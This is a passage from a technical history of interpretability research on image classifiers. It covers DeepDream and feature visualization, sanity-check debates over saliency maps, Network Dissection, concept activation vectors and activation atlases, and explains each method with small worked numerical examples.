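The story that DeepDream came from a single night is probably too simple as well. According to *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*, by Kate Vass Galerie, which sells his work, Mordvintsev had already used AlexNet to make images of 1,000 classes just before DeepDream. Both Miller and the gallery date the breakthrough to May 18, 2015, but an early picture that Bailey reproduces is dated May 16. In every account, though, his motive was a vision researcher's curiosity about how networks work. In 2025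 Mordvintsev told Le Random, in *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, that his contribution was "quite small" and that he had given the public access to what the computer vision community already knew.

DeepDream drew a large public response. In *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, Tyka (2016) reported great interest from machine learning researchers and artists who write code, and announced an exhibition of 29 works made with neural networks. Mordvintsev told Bailey that some people had written to say they chose their doctoral topics because of DeepDream. The artist Mario Klingemann switched off selected activations to get new textures and called this "neural lobotomy". Researchers use the same operation to test what a unit contributes.

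### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

A search that only maximizes a unit's activation tends to cover the image with fine, meaningless patterns. In *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article that brought this line of work together, Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert attributed part of the problem to layers that move their filters more than one pixel at a time.

A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two filter positions, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under only one. If every weight is 1 and the search maximizes the sum of the outputs, the gradients for pixels 2 to 6 are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. This alternation comes from the overlap between filter positions, not from the photograph. The search adds the gradient to the image at every step, so the alternation builds up, and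 in two dimensions it forms a checkerboard. Pooling layers have a similar effect.

The authors did not think this was the full explanation. Many tiny changes can also add up, as they do in adversarial examples. If 10,000 pixels each change by 0.01 in the helpful direction, and their weights have an average size of 0.1, the weighted sum of the pixels rises by 10.

### Penalizing noise and moving the image

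Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sorted the remedies into three families: penalties on high frequencies (patterns that alternate over a few pixels), robustness to transformations, and learned priors (learned assumptions about which images are likely). They placed the remedies on a scale from no constraint to using only real photographs.

The first family includes Mahendran and Vedaldi's total variation penalty and blurring the image a little at every step. A simple blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's. This removes a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, halves a wave that repeats every four pixels, and weakens one that repeats every eight by only about 15%, so repeated blurring suppresses fine patterns much more than coarse ones. But sharp edges also contain high frequencies, so these methods discourage real edges along with the noise.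 In 2016 Tyka used a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, to reduce this problem.

Transformation robustness means searching for an image that still excites the unit after a small random shift, rotation or change of size. In terms of averages, the search maximizes

E[h(T(x))]

where h is the unit's activation and T is a random transformation. DeepDream's jitter is the simplest case. In the example above, the gradients alternate between 1 and 2 because of where the filters fall. If the code shifts the image by an odd number of pixels, takes a step and shifts it back, the 1s and 2s change places. Over many steps each pixel gets about 1.5, and the checkerboard fades. An ear or a wheel survives because the detector responds to it in either position. Even small transformations were very effective, especially when the authors also suppressed high frequencies.

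### Learned priors

Simple penalties encode only a few facts about photographs, so the third family uses another network that has learned far more. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who had produced the fooling images of 2014, developed this approach with colleagues in Germany and Canada.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a code into an image. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a late layer in a close copy of AlexNet. Its training rewarded images that resembled the original, produced similar activations, and could fool another network whose job was to tell real photographs from generated ones. To visualize a unit, the team kept both the generator G and the target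 network fixed and searched for the best code y:

y* = arg max h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The penalty was small (λ = 0.005). The search could only reach images that the generator could produce, which ruled out most of the noise. The pictures looked almost like photographs, with whole objects in believable settings. In 2014, three of the same researchers had argued that classifiers make little use of an object's overall structure. The new pictures suggested that even the last layer retained much of that structure.

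The generator itself might have supplied the structure in the pictures. To test this, the team trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. One network's altered photographs had their quarters shuffled, another's had their color channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. With the same generator, the pictures for units trained on altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colors or washed-out detail, so the generator wasn't simply drawing normal photographs regardless of what the unit had learned. But the test covered only large, deliberate differences in output units, and it doesn't show that every detail in a picture comes from the unit. The pictures also got worse when the target network's design differed more from that of the network the generator was trained on, so a poor picture might reflect a poor match between the two networks.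 The team also found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a unit and how recognizable the image was, and they chose their settings by picking the images that looked best.

The generator had another weakness. Different random starts often led to nearly the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the result was usually a close-up of one plant on a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, explained this by treating the search as sampling from a probability distribution. Each step changes the image x as follows:

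new x = x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(c|x) + noise of size ε₃

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. The ε₁ term makes the image more like a typical photograph, the ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence in class c, and the ε₃ noise term encourages variety. Earlier methods are special cases. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to zero leaves only the classifier term, which can produce adversarial or fooling images. A penalty on large pixel values is a very simple version of the ε₁ term.

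They improved the method by also learning which codes were typical. They turned a code into an image and the image back into a code, then moved the original code toward the one that came back. This produced much more varied pictures, which showed more of what a unit responds to. For an AlexNet unit that earlier researchers had labeled a face detector, the new method produced human faces, dog faces, the windows of a house, and something like green hair above a flesh-colored patch.

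The team's stated motives were ordinary scientific ones. The paper on preferred inputs begins with the search for neurons in human brains that respond to particular people, such as the actor Halle Berry. It describes studying artificial networks as interesting basic science that could also improve those networks. The work's funders included the US National Science Foundation, NASA and the European Research Council.

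### What to maximize

In November 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization*. Although learned priors give the most realistic pictures, they avoided using them because they make it hard to tell what came from the network under study. They also wanted to show that much simpler methods could produce clear pictures.

A searcher first has to decide what to maximize, and the article sets out five options for a network such as InceptionV1:

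| Objective | Quantity the search maximizes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position | Study a single detector in one place |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions | Study a detector across the image |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer | DeepDream |
| Class score | The score before its conversion to a probability | Picture the evidence for a class |
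| Class probability | The probability after conversion | Usually gives poorer pictures |

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert made most of the images in "Feature Visualization" (2017) with the channel objective, which looks for an image that strongly activates a whole channel. For images of a class, they preferred raw class scores to probabilities, as Simonyan's team had. Simonyan's team had avoided probabilities because the search can raise one class's probability by lowering the scores of the others. Olah's team suspected that the conversion to a probability might simply make the search harder.

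Like Erhan's team, they saw advantages in searching for an image that excites a unit over collecting the photographs that excite it most. Photographs contain things that merely occur together, such as a dog and the grass under it, while a search adds only what raises the activation. A search also shows how a picture would have to change to excite another unit as well. But it usually gives just one extreme example, while a collection of photographs can also show weak and moderate responses.

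### Preconditioning

Preconditioning was probably the article's biggest technical contribution, according to its contribution notes. It grew out of Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. He had noticed that his pictures consisted mostly of high frequencies. Blurring the image would suppress them, but the search would need more steps. He instead split the gradient into frequency bands, scaled every band to the same strength and added them back together. This way, ten steps at each of three image sizes gave smooth, colorful pictures in a few seconds on a graphics processor.

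Olah reinterpreted this as the same search carried out in different coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, so a search can adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. The article's method rescales the waves so that all of them have equal energy on average. If A is the matrix that turns the new coordinates z into pixels, then x = Az, and a gradient step of size η in z changes the image by

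ηAAᵀ∇h(x)

Plain gradient ascent would change it by η∇h(x). The extra factor AAᵀ is called a preconditioner.

Suppose an image consists of one broad wave and one fine wave, with typical strengths of 10 and 1, and that raising either strength by one unit raises the activation by the same amount. Plain gradient ascent strengthens both equally, so the fine wave soon becomes far too strong for a natural image. In the new coordinates, one unit of z stands for 10 units of the broad wave but only 1 unit of the fine one. The gradient for the broad wave is therefore 10 times as large, and each unit of movement in z changes that wave 10 times as much, so it grows 100 times as fast as the fine one. The article's searches used Adam, an algorithm that roughly evens out step sizes across coordinates. With Adam, the ratio in this example would be closer to 10 to 1, which is about the proportion found in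 photographs.

Colors need similar treatment. The red, green and blue values in a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so "Feature Visualization" measured these correlations in the training images and chose new color coordinates that removed them.

The change of coordinates doesn't alter which image is best, since every image is still available and excites the unit just as much as before. But it changes the path of the search, and when there are many local peaks, it can change which one the search reaches. "Feature Visualization" leaves open whether it also acts as a hidden constraint. The searches kept improving slowly with more steps, which suggested that the preconditioner might only be speeding them up. But it also seemed to reduce noise with every other constraint turned off.

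For most of the article's pictures they combined the new coordinates with transformation robustness. They ran 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the code did the following:

- padded the image by 16 pixels
- shifted it by up to 16 pixels
- scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05
- rotated it by up to 5 degrees in either direction
- shifted it again by up to 8 pixels
- cropped the padding

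DeepDream ran 40 steps in total by default. The paper acknowledged that comparing methods was difficult because each has many settings, but said the new pictures seemed to look much better and take shape faster.

### A unit for cats, foxes and cars

A single image can still be misleading about what a unit responds to. For channel 143 of the layer mixed4a, the basic search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The researchers then generated several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them, to see what else excited the unit.

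They took their measure of difference from style transfer, a method for repainting a photograph in the style of a painting. For each image they computed a table called a Gram matrix. The entry for channels i and j is the product of the two channels' activations, added up over all positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of i at a position) × (activation of j at the same position)

The table records which channels are active together but not where. Suppose a layer has two channels, and both have an activation of 1 at the same position and 0 elsewhere. Read row by row, the table's entries are (1, 1, 1, 1). Moving the pattern to another position leaves them unchanged, so an image with the same dog's head in another corner does not count as more diverse. If the two channels are active at different positions, the entries are (1, 0, 0, 1). The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between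 the tables, summed over all pairs of images. This similarity is 1 for two tables with the same proportions, and about 0.71 for the two in this example.

With the diversity term, some pictures for channel 143 had no eyes and one had upward curves. *Feature Visualization* concluded that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. A unit in a later layer responded to several kinds of balls.

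Channel 55 of mixed4e was harder to explain. Its pictures showed cats and foxes, but also car bodies. The diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, so these pictures alone would be weak evidence. "Feature Visualization" therefore showed photographs from the dataset beside them, and described the unit as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies. No single description covers both foxes and cars, whereas the face detector that Nguyen's team had studied could pass for a unit with one broad subject. Researchers now call a unit like channel 55 polysemantic.

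"Feature Visualization" concludes from such examples that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets." This was a serious admission, since most of the article's pictures showed single channels. The researchers also considered combinations of channels, such as a "black and white" unit added to a "mosaic" unit, which produced a black-and-white mosaic. But a layer has hundreds of channels and endless possible combinations, and they said they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful ones, or whether any were especially meaningful.

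### The article's debts

The work descended directly from DeepDream. According to its contribution notes, every experiment ran on code that Mordvintsev had written, some of it already published. He discovered the effect of normalizing gradient frequencies and introduced the diversity term. Olah reframed the frequency finding, refined the diversity term and wrote most of the text. Schubert made several of the diagrams and an appendix with pictures of every channel in InceptionV1. All three helped turn the code into a library called Lucid. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid's release in March 2018 and described it as building on the DeepDream work. The library came with notebooks that let anyone reproduce feature visualizations in a browser without installing anything.

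All 19 works in the article's reference list come from computer vision and machine learning, including Erhan's 2009 report and the papers on saliency maps, inversion and adversarial examples. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune wrote or co-wrote four of them, as many as the article's own authors did. The list contains nothing on the risks of advanced AI, and the article gives only a general reason for the work, a growing sense that people need to be able to interpret neural networks. The references are strong evidence that the methods came from vision research, but a technical reference list reveals little about why its authors cared.

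In the acknowledgments, the authors thanked Andrea Vedaldi and Ruth Fong, who worked together at Oxford, along with Tyka, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and several researchers who studied interpretability at Google. The list also includes Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Everyone on it is thanked together for "comments, thoughts and support", which shows that Amodei was in contact with the authors by 2017 but not what he contributed.

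## Tests of saliency maps and the turn to hidden layers, 2016 to 2019

Feature visualization shows what a channel responds to in general, but not why a network labeled one particular photograph "Labrador retriever". Researchers mostly used saliency maps to answer that second question. By 2017 they had many kinds of saliency map, and several groups then found that some of the cleanest maps revealed very little about the network.

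### Clean maps that ignore the class

Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, combines the ReLU rules of backpropagation and the deconvolutional network, so a signal passes backward through a unit only if the signal is positive and the unit was active in the forward pass. The resulting maps look like crisp drawings of the object.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, computed saliency maps for a photograph of a tabby cat using VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet. When they switched to the score of a different class, the gradient map changed greatly, but the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network stayed almost the same. Mahendran and Vedaldi, among others, had already noticed this in 2016.

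To explain it, Nie and colleagues analyzed a small network with random filters. Suppose a patch of the photograph has two pixels, (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive sum when multiplied by the patch, so only they are active, and their average is (1, 0), the patch itself. An ordinary gradient multiplies each active filter by its effect on the class score and adds the results. In a random network, these effects are as often negative as positive. With effects of +1 and −1, the result is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative effects. If enough others remain, their sum reproduces the patch, whichever class the researcher chose. The team estimated that a close copy would need about 1,000 filters of the usual small size.

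The proof assumes random weights, and the argument for trained networks is less rigorous. But the tabby maps came from a trained network, so the problem also occurred in practice.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the images instead of the class. Dumitru Erhan, who had led the 2009 work on activation maximization, was on the team. They built pairs of networks that behave identically but take images in different encodings. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. If a fixed pattern m shifts every image, changing the constant to b − w·m cancels the shift:

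w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

One network took handwritten digits as input with pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a second took the same digits with pixels from −1 to 0. Both had the same outputs and gradients, so their gradient maps were identical. Their maps from guided backpropagation were also identical.

Maps that multiply the gradient by the input differed between the two networks. A pixel with a gradient of 2 on a white stroke scores 2 × 1 = 2 in the first network and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second. On the black background, a pixel with the same gradient scores 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The heatmap moves from the digit to the background, although the two networks behave identically.

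They found a subtler problem in integrated gradients, a method that compares an image with a baseline, often a black image. It multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight line between the two images. Averaging helps when an input's effect on the output has leveled off. Suppose an output equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which makes x look irrelevant. But the average gradient between a baseline of 0 and x = 2 is 0.5, so integrated gradients attributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output, to x.

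With a black baseline, the map stayed the same after the shift because the value for black shifted too. With a baseline of zeros, the map changed. When the team used a checkered pattern as the shift, the map changed with both baselines, and the pattern appeared in it.

These results are slightly weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. Multiplying by the input measures each pixel against zero, which means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the two heatmaps are each correct for a different baseline. But a person looking at a heatmap can't see which baseline it uses. The shift test also doesn't detect the flaw that Nie's team described, since guided backpropagation passes the test.

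### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the most influential test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), work Adebayo did during a residency at Google. They reasoned that a map can help someone debug a network only if it depends on what the network has learned, so they erased what the network had learned and checked whether the map changed.

In one version of the test, researchers replaced trained weights with random ones. They started at the output of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, and worked down to the first layer in 17 stages, making a new map at each. They also randomized each layer separately, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. In the other version, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than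 guessing on new images. If a map for a CT scan looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

Researchers compared saliency maps by eye and with several measures of similarity, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

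| Method | How it makes a map | Constant shift (Kindermans and colleagues) | Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient of the class score for each pixel | Unchanged | Map changes |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel value | Changes | Outline remains, signs scramble |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient times distance from a baseline | Depends on the baseline | Outline remains, signs scramble |
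| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without negative signals | Unchanged | Map hardly changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's channels by their average gradients | Not tested | Map changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Not tested | Map hardly changes |

The gradient and GradCAM passed, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. When the team applied these last two methods to a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible in the maps after many layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input, which puts the photograph into the map whatever the weights are. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high if the team ignored the signs, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the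 top layers.

An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to those of guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to convolution. In a network with a single layer of one 3×3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter positions are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient there is constant, but the pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge appear in the map. A viewer who already expects the object in an image to matter to the network will mistake its outline for an explanation of the network's output.

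### Replies from the defenders of attribution

An earlier workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who were also at Google and were two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline those pixels always score zero, so any two networks agree on them, which inflates the rank correlation between their explanations. Leaving those pixels out lowered the correlation to about 0.4, which is what multiplying the image by random numbers would give. Keeping the signs of the scores brought it to zero. Sundararajan and Taly said they weren't claiming the methods were trustworthy,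 only that this evidence didn't show otherwise.

The full paper came out after this reply and reported results with and without the signs of the attribution values, which narrowed the dispute. The values in an integrated-gradients map do depend on the model's weights, and the remaining question is whether people can see this by looking at the map.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. A digit image contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the digit, and both maps may be right. They made new tasks whose images contained more than one object. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the espresso's group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but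 highlighted both objects for a random one. On tasks like this, it passed the test as easily as the plain gradient did. The tabby photograph that Nie's team used may have the same weakness as the digit images, since it contains only one animal for a map to outline.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy maps never resemble each other, and gradient maps are noisy. Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the layers above, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomization. In a different test, they blurred parts of each image in order of importance and measured how the class probability changed. Guided backpropagation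 clearly beat the gradient on this test, as did layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of the team had helped develop.

Both replies undermine the ranking of methods, though neither disputes that a saliency map should depend on the network. Guided backpropagation did fail to distinguish a trained ImageNet classifier from a random one on ordinary photographs, the kind of image most people would use it on. But failing on one task doesn't prove that a method ignores the network on every task, and passing proves even less about the method.

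Researchers kept using the test anyway, with adjustments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone publishing attributions report at least one of the two randomization checks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the weight test but leaves out one similarity measure because of Binder's criticism. Other tests also gave discouraging results. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), when Hooker's team removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and retrained the network, several methods did little better than random rankings, though later work found that how researchers fill in the removed pixels can distort such results.

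Researchers have since used the same idea to find problems in mechanistic interpretability. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) credits Adebayo's team for the check and applies it to sparse autoencoders. Features from random language models scored surprisingly close to those from trained ones on a common automatic measure of interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead randomized parts of the autoencoder and got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

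### Network Dissection

Even a faithful saliency map shows only which pixels mattered, such as those of an ear, and not whether the network has an ear detector. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), a vision group at MIT, looked for such detectors and counted them. They compared every channel in a layer with a long list of visual concepts, using images in which people had marked where each concept appears.

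They assembled these images from five existing vision datasets and called the collection Broden. It covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, with most examples labeled pixel by pixel. For each channel, they found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time. They enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the image, kept the region above that level, and measured how well the region matched each concept:

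overlap score = area in both the region and the concept ÷ area in either

If a channel's region covers 300 pixels, "lamp" covers 500 and they share 100, the score is 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.14. These pixel counts are totals over the whole dataset. A channel counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their area, but the team reported that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order.

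They also asked crowdworkers whether the labels fit. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, the crowdworkers accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, partly because Broden had few words for simple patterns.

The experiment that mattered most for the later field tested the claim by Szegedy's team that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. Bau's team rotated the 256 channels of that last layer. For example, rotating a dog channel and a wheel channel by 45 degrees gives two new units, 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × wheel and 0.71 × wheel − 0.71 × dog. No information is lost, because the next layer could undo the rotation exactly. But the new units respond to mixtures, so they overlap less with any one concept. After a random rotation, the layer had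 80% fewer distinct detectors. Smaller rotations caused a smaller drop.

That is much better evidence than rows of images judged by eye, and it contradicts the 2013 claim. It shows that channels match concepts better than random directions do, at least for the concepts labeled in Broden. It doesn't show that channels are the best directions available, and some channels clearly mixed concepts. In InceptionV1, one channel responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets.

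The team used the numerical score to compare networks. ResNet, a deeper design, had the largest number of distinct detectors, followed by VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Networks trained on images of places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to color in black-and-white photographs had almost no color detectors. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, lowered the number of detectors without hurting accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspected that it allows the representation in each layer to rotate during training.

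### Concept activation vectors

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has already marked in thousands of images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that lets users define a concept with a few examples of their own. To study stripes, a user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped examples.

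The next step measures whether moving the activations in that direction would raise a class score:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v

Here v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. With two channels, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a sensitivity of 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a little more "stripe" would raise the score for "zebra". The method's final score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. It ignores the size of the sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra photograph would score 1.0.

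Random photographs also yield a vector that may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras.

In InceptionV1, red mattered for recognizing fire engines and stripes for recognizing zebras. A test using 30 photographs per concept from a search engine also confirmed numerically that arms mattered for "dumbbell", as the Inceptionism pictures had suggested. Other, less welcome results showed that the "female" concept was highly relevant to "apron", and a concept for one race to "ping-pong ball".

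The team also tested saliency maps on people. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was correct. Tests on images without captions showed roughly whether each network had learned to use the picture or the words. The team showed saliency maps to 50 crowdworkers and had them rate how much the picture and the caption mattered. The maps led people to the right answer 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The concept scores closely matched the right answer.

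This study is small, comes from the inventors of a rival method, and covers only two kinds of saliency map. But it bears directly on the question left open by the exchange over integrated gradients, because a map can contain information that the person looking at it does not take in.

The final example was a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. It often rated mild cases as moderate, and the scores showed that it was giving weight to a kind of aneurysm typical of moderate cases. The doctor consulted on the results wanted to make the network rely less on these aneurysms. A heatmap can't easily suggest that kind of correction. But the method can only test for features that someone has already thought of, such as the aneurysms.

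### The Building Blocks of Interpretability

In March 2018, Olah's group combined feature visualization with attribution in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Olah and Satyanarayan argued that the pixels highlighted by saliency maps are poor units of explanation, because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbors and changes with the lighting. They also objected that a saliency map shows only one class at a time and doesn't show what the network detected at a given spot.

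They started with the activations of InceptionV1 for one photograph. At each position, the layer mixed4d outputs 528 numbers, one per channel. The article pairs each number with a feature visualization of its channel and sorts the pairs by strength. A reader then sees a floppy ear, a snout and some fur instead of three channel numbers. They called this a semantic dictionary. They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in droopiness, length and surroundings, and the label "floppy ear" would cover them all.

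To find out which channels mattered for a class, they multiplied each activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, and added up the products over all positions:

attribution of a channel = Σ (activation at a position) × (gradient at that position)

Suppose the ear channel has an activation of 5 at one position, and the gradient of the "Labrador retriever" score with respect to that activation is 0.4. The channel contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the score. A snout channel with an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.1 contributes only 0.8, although it is more active. This is the older gradient-times-input method applied to hidden channels instead of pixels. It also works between two hidden layers, for example to estimate which earlier channels supported the ear detector. The pooling layers in InceptionV1 added noise and checkerboard patterns to the gradients, which the team smoothed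 out when they computed attribution to positions.

Hundreds of channels at 196 positions are far too many for a person to take in. To group them, the article uses non-negative matrix factorization. It arranges the activations in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates the table as a product:

A ≈ W × H, with no negative numbers in W or H

Each row of H is a group of channels, and the matching column of W records how strongly that group is active at each position. If the ear and snout channels have activations (4, 2) at one position on a dog's head and (2, 1) at another, a single group (2, 1) with strengths 2 and 1 describes both. For mixed4d, six groups would replace 103,488 activations with 4,344 numbers. The team found the groups easier to interpret because they can only add together. However, each photograph needs its own set of groups.

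The article also discusses how far readers should trust its methods, including whether a channel has the same meaning in different images. Based on their earlier work, the researchers thought many channels in InceptionV1 did, but they acknowledged that others were polysemantic. They chose this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they didn't know why. Bau's count put it behind two other designs, so they may have had this impression partly because they had studied InceptionV1 the most.

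Their other worry was attribution, and they cited the shift test. A deeper difficulty is that inputs can interact. Consider

f(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1)

at a = 1 and b = 1, where the output is 1. Raise a from 0 first and nothing happens, so b gets all the credit. Raise b first and a gets it. Activation times gradient gives 1 to each, which adds up to twice the output. Olah and Satyanarayan call such attributions path-dependent. They argued that the problem disappears between neighboring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear, and that across longer distances attribution to high-level features had been much more consistent than attribution to pixels. The argument about neighboring layers is sound apart from the ReLU, and it points toward studying the weights between them directly. The claim about longer distances rested on their experience.

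### Activation Atlases

A semantic dictionary covers only one photograph. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of everything a layer represents. Pictures of single channels don't provide that overview, because channels rarely act alone. The team compared channels to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal little about the words people make from them.

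They built an atlas of InceptionV1 in four steps:

- They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded all the channels in a layer at one random position in each.
- An algorithm called UMAP placed these million lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
- They laid a grid over the map and averaged the lists in each cell.
- For each average, they searched for an image that produces similar activations, and labeled the cell with the class it most supports.

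In layer mixed4c, animal heads occupy one corner, with fur, legs and the ground below them. Sand shades into beaches and then open water. Text and people are on the other side. Concepts combine in later layers. For example, sand and water are separate in mixed4c but have merged into sandbars by mixed5b.

An atlas for a single class can expose a network's mistakes. When the team compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one picture on the scuba side looked round, shiny and metallic, and was most strongly associated with "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. The atlas for "great white shark" contained something that looked like a baseball, probably because red stitching on white resembles a shark's teeth and gums. When the team pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a gray whale, the network's classification changed to "great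 white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

Ludwig Schubert then tested ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class, comparing them with patches of random noise to make sure they weren't just covering up the original animal. The patches produced the predicted wrong answer in about two of every five images, and in about half if he could choose the best corner and size. Patches that an algorithm designs to fool a network work far more reliably, but here people had looked inside a network and predicted a specific error. Causing that error is a stronger check on an interpretation than asking whether a picture looks right. The test covered only one network and hand-picked pairs of classes, and noodle patches were less effective at making the network label a frying pan as a wok.

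The layout of the atlas depends on the settings of the mapping algorithm, and two atlases are hard to compare. Paths across the atlas may not correspond to paths through the original activations. The method also averages whole lists of activations, which discards information about how channels combine. Carter and colleagues considered this a serious limitation and thought matrix factorization might help.

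### What came from vision and what from data visualization

Network Dissection was vision research. It appeared at CVPR, drew on the field's own datasets and compared its procedure to how neuroscientists study cells. The US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and Toyota were among its funders. By the time of a longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the US defense research agency DARPA was also funding the work through a program on explainable AI.

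Concept vectors drew on a wider mix of fields. The mathematics came from machine learning research on linear classifiers inside networks, and Mordvintsev, Olah and Schubert shared their DeepDream code. The experiment with crowdworkers and the requirement that non-experts be able to use the method are typical of human-computer interaction research. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, two of the paper's authors, were known for their work in data visualization.

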